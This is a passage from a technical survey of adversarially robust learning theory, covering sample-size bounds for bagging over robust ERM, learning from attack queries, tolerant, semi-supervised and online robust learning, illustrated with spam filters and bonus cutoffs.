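Let $g$ be the share of subsets whose classifier is wrong on at least $q/5$ of the chosen versions. The average number of errors over all subsets is at most $gq+(1-g)q/5$. This average is also at least $q/4$, so $g$ must be at least 1/16.

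Next, count the patterns of errors. The chosen versions are only $q$ fixed points, and $H$ can label them in at most $(eq/d)^d$ ways if $q\geq d$. One pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least a share

$$\frac{1}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

of all subsets. But a classifier trained on example $i$ is right about every version of $x_i$, including $z_i$. So every subset that produces this pattern must omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error. Only a share $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets, at most, omit that many given examples. Comparing the two shares gives

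$$2^{q/5}\leq16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left-hand side grows exponentially in $q$, while the right-hand side grows only as a power of $q$. The inequality fails at $q=60d$ for every $d\geq1$, so $q$ must be less than $60d$.

The proof does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets, because it needs only one version of each bad example. Uniform convergence has to account for every version that any member of $H$ might get wrong, which is why it fails for the filters with hidden errors.

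The bound on $q$ also limits the risk on new inputs. Training on $n$ examples and testing on a fresh one is the same, on average, as drawing $n+1$ examples and leaving one out at random for testing. The average worst-case risk is therefore at most $60d/(n+1)$.

A bound on expected risk alone gives weak confidence. By Markov's inequality, the risk is below $60d/(n\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, so 99 per cent confidence would require 100 times as many examples. To avoid this, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first $t$ examples for every $t$ from about $n/4$ to $n-1$, and take a majority vote of the resulting votes. A majority vote has at most twice the average risk of the votes it combines. That average is small with high probability, and confidence $1-\delta$ adds only a term of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$ to the risk bound.

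For some classes, a member of $H$ can replace the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number $k_p$, the smallest $k\geq2$ with the following property: for any finite collection of members of $H$, some member agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a share $1/k$ of the collection dissents. For thresholds $k_p=2$, because the median threshold reproduces the majority vote. A proper learner then needs on the order of

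$$\frac{k_p\,d\log k_p+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples in the realizable case, with or without an adversary. For the joined class of filters, no finite $k$ works. Each hidden text has only one dissenter among the filters for its group, but no member of $H$ agrees with the others everywhere.

### When no member is perfect

In the agnostic case, a plain majority vote can have twice the risk of the mixture it replaces, so Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the score $g(z)$, the share of classifiers that give $z$ the label 1, and learn a threshold for it. The learner computes scores by binomial bagging on the first $t$ examples, for $t$ from about $n/3$ to $2n/3$, and averages them. It then picks the threshold $u$ with the lowest empirical worst-case risk on the last third of the sample. The final classifier assigns $z$ the label 1 when $g(z)\geq u$.

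Choosing $u$ takes few examples, no matter what the perturbation sets are. As with a cutoff on hours, only the highest score among an example's versions matters if its label is 0, and only the lowest if its label is 1.

A good threshold also always exists. Suppose a share $p$ of the classifiers mislabel the worst version of an input. If we pick the threshold $u$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the thresholded score fails on that input with probability $p$. The average worst-case risk over all thresholds therefore equals the mixture's, so at least one threshold does no worse.

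In the four-message example, the even mixture of filters C and D had a risk of 3/8. With spam as label 1, the mixture gives the edited texts $s$ and $t$ a score of 1/2. Thresholds up to 1/2 block both texts and give filter B, which has risk 1/4. Higher thresholds let both through and give filter A, which has risk 1/2. These two risks average 3/8, and a learner with enough held-out mail will choose B. Choosing a threshold this way would also remove the factor of 2 from Ahmadi and colleagues' guarantee for masked images, though it would require some held-out examples.

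The counting proof needs a change here, because robust ERM may now be wrong about examples it was trained on. It makes no more errors on them than the best classifier for the full sample does. The rest of the analysis compares errors on kept and omitted examples, using the Rademacher complexity of $H$ at one version per example. If $R_H$ is the lowest worst-case risk in $H$, the final classifier's worst-case risk is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

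$$R_H+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R_H\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. Since $R_H$ is at most 1, a sample of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is always enough. If $R_H$ is small, fewer examples suffice. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and the $\delta$ term, the general rate gives 1,000 examples, but the bound gives about 190 when $R_H$ is 4 per cent.

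### How many examples the rates mean

The table compares the formulas for $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, with natural logarithms and without constants or the $\delta$ term.

| Learner | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (2019), if $d^*=2{,}047$ | 2,500,000 | 3,000,000,000 |
| Compression (2019), if $d^*=10$ | 6,900 | 2,200,000 |
| Bootstrap bagging (August 2026) | 100 | 140,000 |
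| Binomial bagging (September 2026) | 100 | 1,000 |

Montasser's agnostic figure is larger because he used a general reduction from the agnostic to the realizable case, which adds a factor of $\log^2 n$. The figures in the last row match the rates for ordinary learning. Since ordinary learning is the special case $U(x)=\{x\}$, no learner can have better rates for every perturbation map.

Planning a project around 100 examples would be a mistake, though. The bound of $60d/(n+1)$ on the average risk requires about 6,000 examples to reach 0.1, and a high-confidence guarantee requires even more. Montasser's proof multiplies an unspecified constant by 448.

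Much of this comes from the proofs rather than the learners. The number 60 has to work for every $d$, but for $d=10$ the inequality from the counting proof already fails at $q=349$, which lowers the requirement from 6,000 examples to about 3,500. The proof also allows for every error pattern that $H$ could produce, while robust ERM may produce only a few. The true requirement could be much closer to 100, but no proof shows this.

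The lower bound for the two Gaussian clouds is consistent with these rates, because classifying them takes far fewer examples than the rates allow, even under attack. Linear classifiers on 10,000 features have $d=10{,}001$, so even without its constant the realizable rate gives about 100,000 examples at $\varepsilon=0.1$, while simple averaging needed about ten.

### The price in calls to robust ERM

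Both 2026 learners can vote over a random selection of resamples instead of every possible one, as long as the selection's vote stays close to the full vote at every point the adversary might choose. This condition is uniform convergence with the roles of points and hypotheses swapped, so the number of calls depends on $d^*$.

Ordinary learning, which has no adversary, needs far fewer resamples. Larsen used $18\ln(2n/\delta)$, which is about 220 for 1,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, and later researchers reduced the number to three. A vote among so few classifiers will be wrong at some rare points. These errors hardly matter in ordinary learning, but an adversary will look for them.

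Montasser proved that the dependence on $d^*$ is unavoidable for a learner that knows $H$ only through calls to robust ERM. In the simplest case of his construction, $d=1$ and $d^*=3$. The class contains a huge number of hypotheses $f_1,f_2,f_3,\dots$, and at each point all of them give the correct answer except for at most one dissenter. Suppose two calls have returned $f_1$ and $f_2$, and consider two points $u$ and $v$:

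| Point | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | All other hypotheses | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | − | + | + | + |
| $v$ | − | + | − | − |

$f_1$ and $f_2$ each assign the same label to $u$ and $v$, although the correct labels are opposite. Montasser scrambles the points at random so that nothing else distinguishes them, which makes any combination of $f_1$ and $f_2$ no better than a guess. Adding a third hypothesis, $f_3$, solves the problem because the majority vote of the three is correct at both points.

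For general $d$, each point has up to $2^d-1$ dissenters and $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$. For every sample size, there are classes of this kind on which a learner that makes at most $d^*-1$ calls has worst-case risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. A larger sample doesn't help, because the construction can include enough hypotheses that the perfect one is unlikely to be among those returned.

For the hardest classes, this means at least 2,047 calls at $d=10$ and about 2.1 million at $d=20$. If each call takes an hour, 2,047 calls take 85 days on one machine. Bagging can run all the calls in parallel, but boosting must run them in sequence because each result determines the next weights. For linear classifiers, $d^*$ grows only in proportion to $d$, so the number of calls doesn't grow exponentially.

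The two bagging methods also differ in how many calls they make. In the realizable case, Montasser's makes on the order of $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ calls in total. Hanneke and Shaeiri's shortcut makes slightly more than that for each of about $3n/4$ starting portions of the sample. Their agnostic learner, as they state it, averages over every subset. Montasser's agnostic learner needs more data, but makes only about $d^*(\log n+\log(1/\delta))$ calls.

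Every call must also return a true robust ERM. The counting proof requires each classifier to be correct on every perturbed version of every example it was trained on, which adversarial training of a neural network doesn't guarantee. Voting among such networks may still help, but the theorems don't cover it.

### What remains unknown for a particular class and adversary

The 2026 rates are the best possible in terms of $d$ alone, but a particular perturbation map can make learning far easier. For example, suppose messages have infinitely many features, $H$ contains the linear classifiers through the origin, and the adversary can rewrite all but ten features. The VC dimension of $H$ is infinite, but a learner can ignore the features the adversary can rewrite and learn a linear classifier on the other ten, which takes on the order of ten examples.

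To make full use of the map, a learner may need to know what the adversary can do to inputs outside the sample. The 2022 paper calls a learner local if it looks up $U(x)$ only for its training inputs, as the 2019 learner and both forms of bagging do. Suppose that for every number $j$ there is a spam message, a legitimate message and a third text $z_j$. Every member of $H$ labels the spam and legitimate messages correctly, and for every possible labeling of the third texts, some member of $H$ produces it. For each $j$, a coin toss decides which of the two messages the adversary can turn into $z_j$.

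A learner given the whole map can label $z_j$ by the message it can come from, without any examples. A local learner can determine the result of the toss only for the numbers in its sample. If the mail is spread evenly over $3n$ numbers, then after $n$ examples the learner must guess the toss for at least two thirds of them. Half of its guesses are wrong on average, and each wrong guess causes an error on one of the two messages, so the average risk is at least 1/6. This doesn't contradict the 2026 guarantees, because $H$ has infinite VC dimension here.

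The dimension $D_U(H)$ accounts for both examples, and it gives the right sample size for any class and map up to logarithmic factors. But computing it means considering every way of choosing one end of each edge in an enormous graph. Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that a simpler quantity could replace it, namely the largest $n$ for which some finite part of the graph gives every dataset an edge at each of its $n$ examples. Without an adversary, this simpler quantity is the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed the conjecture as open in September 2026.

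## Learning when the perturbation sets are unknown or the demands are changed

Bagging calls robust ERM, which must account for every perturbed version of every training input. A company may have no description of those versions, only a program that attacks classifiers. It may have software only for ordinary learning, have too few labels, or receive its inputs one at a time with no fixed distribution behind them. Learning is still possible in each of these situations, though sometimes with a weaker guarantee.

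### Querying an attack instead of describing the sets

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) replaces the description of $U$ with a perfect attack procedure. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example $(x,y)$, and the procedure either returns a version in $U(x)$ that the classifier gets wrong or reports that none exists. A designer can protect against several kinds of attack by running one such procedure for each kind.

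Their simplest method, CycleRobust, uses an online learner, which revises its classifier after each mistake:

1. Start with the online learner's initial classifier.
2. Go through the training examples in order, submitting the current classifier with each one.
3. If the procedure returns a bad version $z$ of $x_i$, give $(z,y_i)$ to the online learner and continue with the revised classifier.
4. Repeat the pass until one finds no errors, then output the classifier.

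Suppose the cutoff for a bonus can be any whole number of hours from 1 to 64. The online learner always uses the middle of the cutoffs that fit every record it has received. One employee worked 30 hours and deserves no bonus, and another worked 50 and deserves one. The manager can change each record by up to 8 hours, but the learner isn't given this information.

| Query | Possible cutoffs | Cutoff submitted | Employee | Bad version returned |
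|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 64 | 32 | 30 hours | 35 |
| 2 | 36 to 64 | 50 | 50 hours | 45 |
| 3 | 36 to 45 | 40 | 30 hours | none |
| 4 | 36 to 45 | 40 | 50 hours | none |

The final cutoff withstands every change the manager can make to these two records, although the learner never found out how large the changes could be.

Each mistake removes at least half of the possible cutoffs, so this learner makes at most six mistakes. No learner can guarantee fewer, because an opponent can keep asking about a record in the middle of the remaining cutoffs and declare the learner's answer wrong. The Littlestone dimension $L$ of a class $H$ is the most mistakes such an opponent can force on every learner while some member of $H$ still fits all the declared labels. Equivalently, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of points in which some member of $H$ produces the labels along each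 path from the root.

At most $L$ passes can find an error, and one more confirms that none is left, so CycleRobust makes at most $n(L+1)$ queries. (Montasser and colleagues leave out the last pass and give $nL$.) The final classifier depends only on the examples that caused an update, of which there are at most $L$. If some member of $H$ is perfect, its worst-case risk is therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

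$$\frac{2\left(L\ln4+\ln(1/\delta)\right)}{n-2L}.$$

For $L=6$, 1,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, this is 2.6 per cent.

Some very simple classes have infinite $L$, such as thresholds on the real numbers, for which $d=1$. For such a class, no fixed number of queries is always enough, even if the learner knows $D$ exactly. Suppose the manager can turn one employee's record into anything at or above a hidden cutoff, and another's into anything below it. The first employee deserves a bonus and the second doesn't. Only a threshold at the hidden cutoff labels all of these possible records correctly, so the learner has to search for it. With about a million possible cutoffs, Montasser and colleagues' lower bound is ten queries, and it grows without limit as the number of cutoffs increases.

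They also found a learner whose sample size doesn't depend on $L$. It needs on the order of $d\,d^{*2}/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, but its number of queries is exponential in $d^2d^{*2}$. In the agnostic case, a weighted vote has worst-case risk at most twice the lowest in $H$, plus $\varepsilon$, and uses about $n^2$ queries. To remove the factor of 2, they run CycleRobust on every subset of the sample, which is impossible in practice even for 100 examples.

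### When the attack can miss errors

For practical attacks such as PGD, which are imperfect, Montasser and colleagues guarantee only a low error rate against future attacks by the same procedure. The learner attacks its current classifier once on each new example and revises it whenever the attack succeeds. It stops when a classifier has survived enough attacks in a row.

Suppose $L=6$ and some member of $H$ always withstands the attack. The learner then goes through at most seven classifiers. A classifier that fails against more than 5 per cent of attacks has less than a 0.14 per cent chance of withstanding 132 in a row. So $7 \times 132 = 924$ examples are enough to find, with 99 per cent confidence, a classifier that fails against at most 5 per cent of attacks.

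A stronger attack may still easily break a classifier that passes the test. If a gradient search always starts where the classifier's score is flat, it never finds an error, so the first classifier passes.

If a company can keep revising its classifier after release, and some member of $H$ correctly labels all allowed versions of every input, an online learner suffers at most $L$ successful attacks in total, whoever the attacker is and even if the attacker changes methods. But the company has to notice each successful attack and find out the true label. This is plausible for spam that users report, but much less so for an attack designed to go unnoticed.

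### Using only an ordinary learner

If the learner knows the perturbed versions of its training inputs but has only software for ordinary learning, it can use the reduction that Montasser and colleagues published in 2020, which runs boosting inside boosting. The outer layer keeps a weight for every version of every training example. In each round, it draws a small sample of versions according to these weights and passes their originals to the inner layer, which produces a majority vote that is right about all versions of those originals.

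Because of this replacement, a few original examples determine the final vote, as in the 2019 learner, and the sample size doesn't depend on $k$. The number of calls to the ordinary learner is of order

$$(\ln n+\ln k)^2+\ln(1/\delta).$$

The constants are large. If each layer runs for 112 times the logarithm of the number of versions it handles, counted in rounds, and the inner layer receives 100 examples at a time, 1,000 examples with ten versions each take about 800,000 calls. With a million versions each, the number of calls rises only to about 4.8 million. Each call uses a small sample, but the outer layer then has to update a billion weights.

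The sample size is again of order $d\,d^{*2}/\varepsilon$ up to logarithms, where $d$ and $d^*$ now describe the classifiers the ordinary learner can return. The 2026 results should improve this. Hanneke and Shaeiri's counting proof works for any procedure that correctly classifies every version of its training examples and always returns classifiers from one class of finite VC dimension. The inner layer meets both conditions with votes of about $d^*$ classifiers, and CycleRobust meets them with a suitable online learner. Such votes have VC dimension of order $d\,d^*\log d^*$, so bagging either procedure should remove roughly one factor of $d^*$ from the sample size.

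No reduction can be fast for every problem. Sébastien Bubeck and co-authors showed in 2019 that, under plausible assumptions about computational complexity, some problems are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but intractable to learn robustly.

### Allowing some tolerance in the radius

A designer who chooses a radius of 8/255 would probably be just as happy with 8.8/255. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) uses this indifference to make learning easier. The learner's worst-case risk at radius $r$ has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best that $H$ can do at the larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$:

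$$R_r(\hat h)\leq\min_{h\in H}R_{(1+\gamma)r}(h)+\varepsilon.$$

How much this weakens the guarantee depends on the data. In the company where half of the employees work 36 hours and half work 44, a cutoff at 40 is perfect if the manager can change records by up to 3.9 hours. With $\gamma=0.1$, the comparison radius is 4.29, where the two groups' records overlap and the lowest risk is 1/2. A classifier no better than guessing can then satisfy the guarantee. When the data are well separated, the guarantee isn't weakened at all. At the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 training images, the balls don't start to overlap until $\gamma$ reaches about 2.4.

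The first tolerant learner needed a number of examples linear in $d$, while the best general guarantee without tolerance could be exponential in $d$. But it used a complicated compression method. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) extended the definition to sets of any shape by adding every point within $\gamma$ of $U(x)$. Robust ERM then worked, but only under extra conditions on the classifiers and the sets.

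Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, removed these conditions in the realizable case with a two-step learner. It runs robust ERM once at radius $(1+\gamma)r$ to get a classifier $h$. It then labels a version $z$ with the majority of $h$'s labels over the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$. They call the result "almost proper" because it is a smoothed member of $H$.

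Smoothing removes errors that occupy too little space to find. Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong on some $z$ within $r$ of $x$. Then $h$ is wrong on at least half of the small ball around $z$. That ball lies inside the large ball around $x$ and, with $p$ features, fills a share

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)^p$$

of it. So $h$ is wrong on at least half that share of the large ball, and a finite list of points in the ball is enough to detect every error region of this size. The analysis can therefore use the bound for short lists, although the learner never has to construct one. The sample size is of order

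$$\frac{d\left(\log d+p\log(1+1/\gamma)\right)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

up to further logarithmic factors.

In the agnostic case, the learner uses a grid with a point within $\gamma r$ of every input. It runs robust ERM on the grid points within $(1+\gamma)r$ of each training input, and gives a new version the label predicted at its nearest grid point. For hours with $r=3$ and $\gamma=1/3$, a grid point every two hours is enough, and each employee has at most five grid points within range. For images, the grid would be far too large to use.

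Even with tolerance, a learner that must output a member of $H$ can fail at every sample size. Ashtiani and colleagues showed this by adapting the 2019 class of filters with hidden errors, again with $d=1$. Each filter now errs on an infinite sequence of points that approach the original input, so every ball around that input, however small, contains errors. The filter's worst-case loss is therefore the same at both radii, and tolerance makes no difference. (To cover every sample size with one class, each filter must also be wrong about the original inputs of the other groups, as in 2019, but their proof omits this detail.) The errors have no volume, so a single smoothing step removes them all.

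Tolerance no longer has an advantage in sample size after the 2026 rates, which are linear in $d$ and do not depend on $p$ or $\gamma$, even though the learner competes with the best classifier at radius $r$ itself. The tolerant bound now looks large by comparison, since its term $p\ln(1+1/\gamma)$ is about 7,400 for CIFAR-10 images and $\gamma=0.1$.

Tolerance still allows a simpler learner, which calls robust ERM once, whereas competing at radius $r$ can take thousands of calls for the hardest classes. That seems to me a good trade if each call means training a network for days and the data are well separated. However, each prediction requires running $h$ many times, as in randomised smoothing.

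### Learning from few labels

A robust learner may need many inputs but very few labels. In the earlier example, each number $j$ has a spam message, a legitimate message and a third text $z_j$. Now suppose that either message can become $z_j$, and that the company receives only one message from each of $m$ pairs. To label $z_j$ correctly, the learner has to know which message of the pair the company receives, so it must see most of the $m$ messages that occur. But it needs no labels, because every member of $H$ labels the original messages correctly.

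*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) expresses this kind of gap as a difference between two dimensions. The number of labels a semi-supervised learner needs depends on $d_U$, the counterpart of the VC dimension for whole perturbation sets. In the example $d_U=0$, since $H$ can give each message's versions only one common label. A supervised learner needs a sample size at least proportional to the second dimension, which is the largest number of shared versions, like the $z_j$, that could each come from either of two originals, in any combination. In the example this number is $m$, which can be as large as we like. Ordinary learning has no such gap when the guarantee must hold for every distribution.

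Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. For each member of $H$, mark the inputs whose versions it doesn't all label the same way, and count these as errors.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a classifier $h_1$ from this modified class, with the ordinary loss. The class has VC dimension $d_U$.
3. Label the unlabelled inputs with $h_1$.
4. Run a robust supervised learner on them and output its classifier $h_2$.

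The classifier $h_1$ may be easy to attack, but it is only used to label unperturbed inputs. In the realizable case, suppose it mislabels a fraction $\varepsilon/3$ of them. The perfect member of $H$ then has worst-case risk at most $\varepsilon/3$ under $h_1$'s labels, and the robust learner adds at most another $\varepsilon/3$. Switching back to the true labels adds at most $\varepsilon/3$ more, so the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$.

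Any better robust learner can replace the one in step 4. The 2022 guarantee required about $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$ unlabelled inputs. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner reduces this to the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, because their bound improves when the best risk is as small as $\varepsilon/3$.

If no classifier in $H$ is perfect, using fewer labels reduces accuracy. When the lowest worst-case risk in $H$ is $\eta$, the same steps reach a risk of $3\eta+\varepsilon$. One $\eta$ is the best classifier's risk, another comes from the wrong labels that $h_1$ supplies, and the third comes from returning to the true labels. With a number of labels proportional to $d_U$, no method can guarantee a factor below 3/2 for every class. If $\eta$ is 2 per cent, the algorithm guarantees a risk of about 6 per cent, and the lower bound is 3 per cent. Reaching $\eta+\varepsilon$ can require as many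 labels as supervised learning, even if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs.

Unlabelled data don't make proper learning possible in general, but they do if the learner knows exactly which inputs can occur and some member of $H$ labels every perturbed version of those inputs correctly. The learner can then discard every member of $H$ that labels two versions of an input that can occur differently, and run ordinary ERM on the rest.

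### Inputs that arrive one at a time

All these sample sizes assume that the examples come from a fixed distribution. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) drops this assumption. In each round, the adversary shows the learner an altered input $z_t$, and the learner predicts a label. The adversary then reveals an original input $x_t$ that could have become $z_t$, and its label. The adversary may choose the inputs and labels freely, as long as some member of $H$ correctly labels every version of every original.

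The smallest mistake bound a learner can guarantee is the adversarial Littlestone dimension, $L_U$. Each node of its tree holds two inputs that share a perturbed version, one for label 0 and one for label 1. For every path from the root, some member of $H$ must be right about all versions of the inputs chosen along it. If we replace each pair with its shared version, we get an ordinary Littlestone tree, so $L_U$ never exceeds $L$.

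$L_U$ can be far smaller than $L$. If the manager can turn any record into any other, thresholds on all real numbers have infinite $L$ but $L_U$ at most 1, because the first revealed label determines whether to predict "always yes" or "always no". A learner that doesn't know $U$ can't draw this conclusion from the first label.

To predict, the learner lists the inputs that could have been perturbed into $z_t$ under each label. It compares every candidate for label 0 with every candidate for label 1, and the winner is the one that would leave a set of hypotheses with the larger $L_U$. If some candidate wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts that candidate's label. If the prediction is wrong, the true original input must have lost a comparison, and the $L_U$ of the remaining hypotheses falls by at least one.

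If no member of $H$ is perfect, the goal is low regret. This is the learner's number of mistakes minus the number of rounds in which the best member of $H$ errs on some version of $x_t$. Over $T$ rounds, the lowest expected regret that a learner can guarantee lies between the orders of

$$\sqrt{T L_U}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{T L_U\log T}.$$

For 10,000 rounds and $L_U=6$, these bounds are about 245 and 743, ignoring constant factors. The method behind the upper bound combines a separate predictor for every set of up to six rounds in which the learner might have revised its classifier. There are about $10^{21}$ such sets, so nobody could run the method as described.

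Ashkezari also considered a learner that knows only a finite family $G$ of maps, one of which is the true $U$. The learner runs one predictor for each map and follows the majority, dropping every predictor that errs. When none is left, it brings them all back. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining predictors, and the one with the true map errs at most $L_U$ times. The total is therefore at most

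$$(L_U+1)\log_2|G|+L_U.$$

(The paper omits the last term, but without it the bound would allow no mistakes when $G$ contains a single map.) With 16 possible maps and $L_U=6$, the limit is 34 mistakes. The bound depends on the true map's dimension, so it holds even if other maps in the family have infinite dimension. If the largest dimension in the family, $L^*$, is finite, a randomised learner's expected number of mistakes is at most $L^*$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{L^*\log|G|}+\log|G|$.

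The learner sees the original input after every round, which is a strong assumption. An audit of the time clock could supply the original, but a mail filter rarely has access to a spammer's message as it was before the edits.

### Which formulation fits which situation

The guarantees in the table assume that some member of $H$ is perfect, except in the row on tolerance.

| Situation | Formulation | Guarantee | Main cost or limit |
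|---|---|---|---|
| No description of the sets, but an exact attack procedure | Attack queries | Worst-case risk at most $\varepsilon$ | Up to $n(L+1)$ queries; $L$ must be finite |
| An attack that can miss errors | Training until a classifier survives | Error at most $\varepsilon$ against that attack | A stronger attack may succeed |
| Successful attacks come to light after release | Continued updates | At most $L$ successful attacks | Needs the true label each time |
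| Known finite lists and only ordinary learning software | Boosting inside boosting | Worst-case risk at most $\varepsilon$ | About $(\ln n+\ln k)^2$ calls, with large constants |
| The exact radius matters little | Tolerance | Within $\varepsilon$ of the best at $(1+\gamma)r$ | Sample size grows with the number of features |
| Many inputs but few labels | Semi-supervised learning | Worst-case risk at most $\varepsilon$ with about $d_U/\varepsilon$ labels | Up to three times the best risk if no classifier is perfect |
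| No fixed distribution, and originals revealed later | Robust online learning | At most $L_U$ mistakes | Needs the map, or a finite family containing it |
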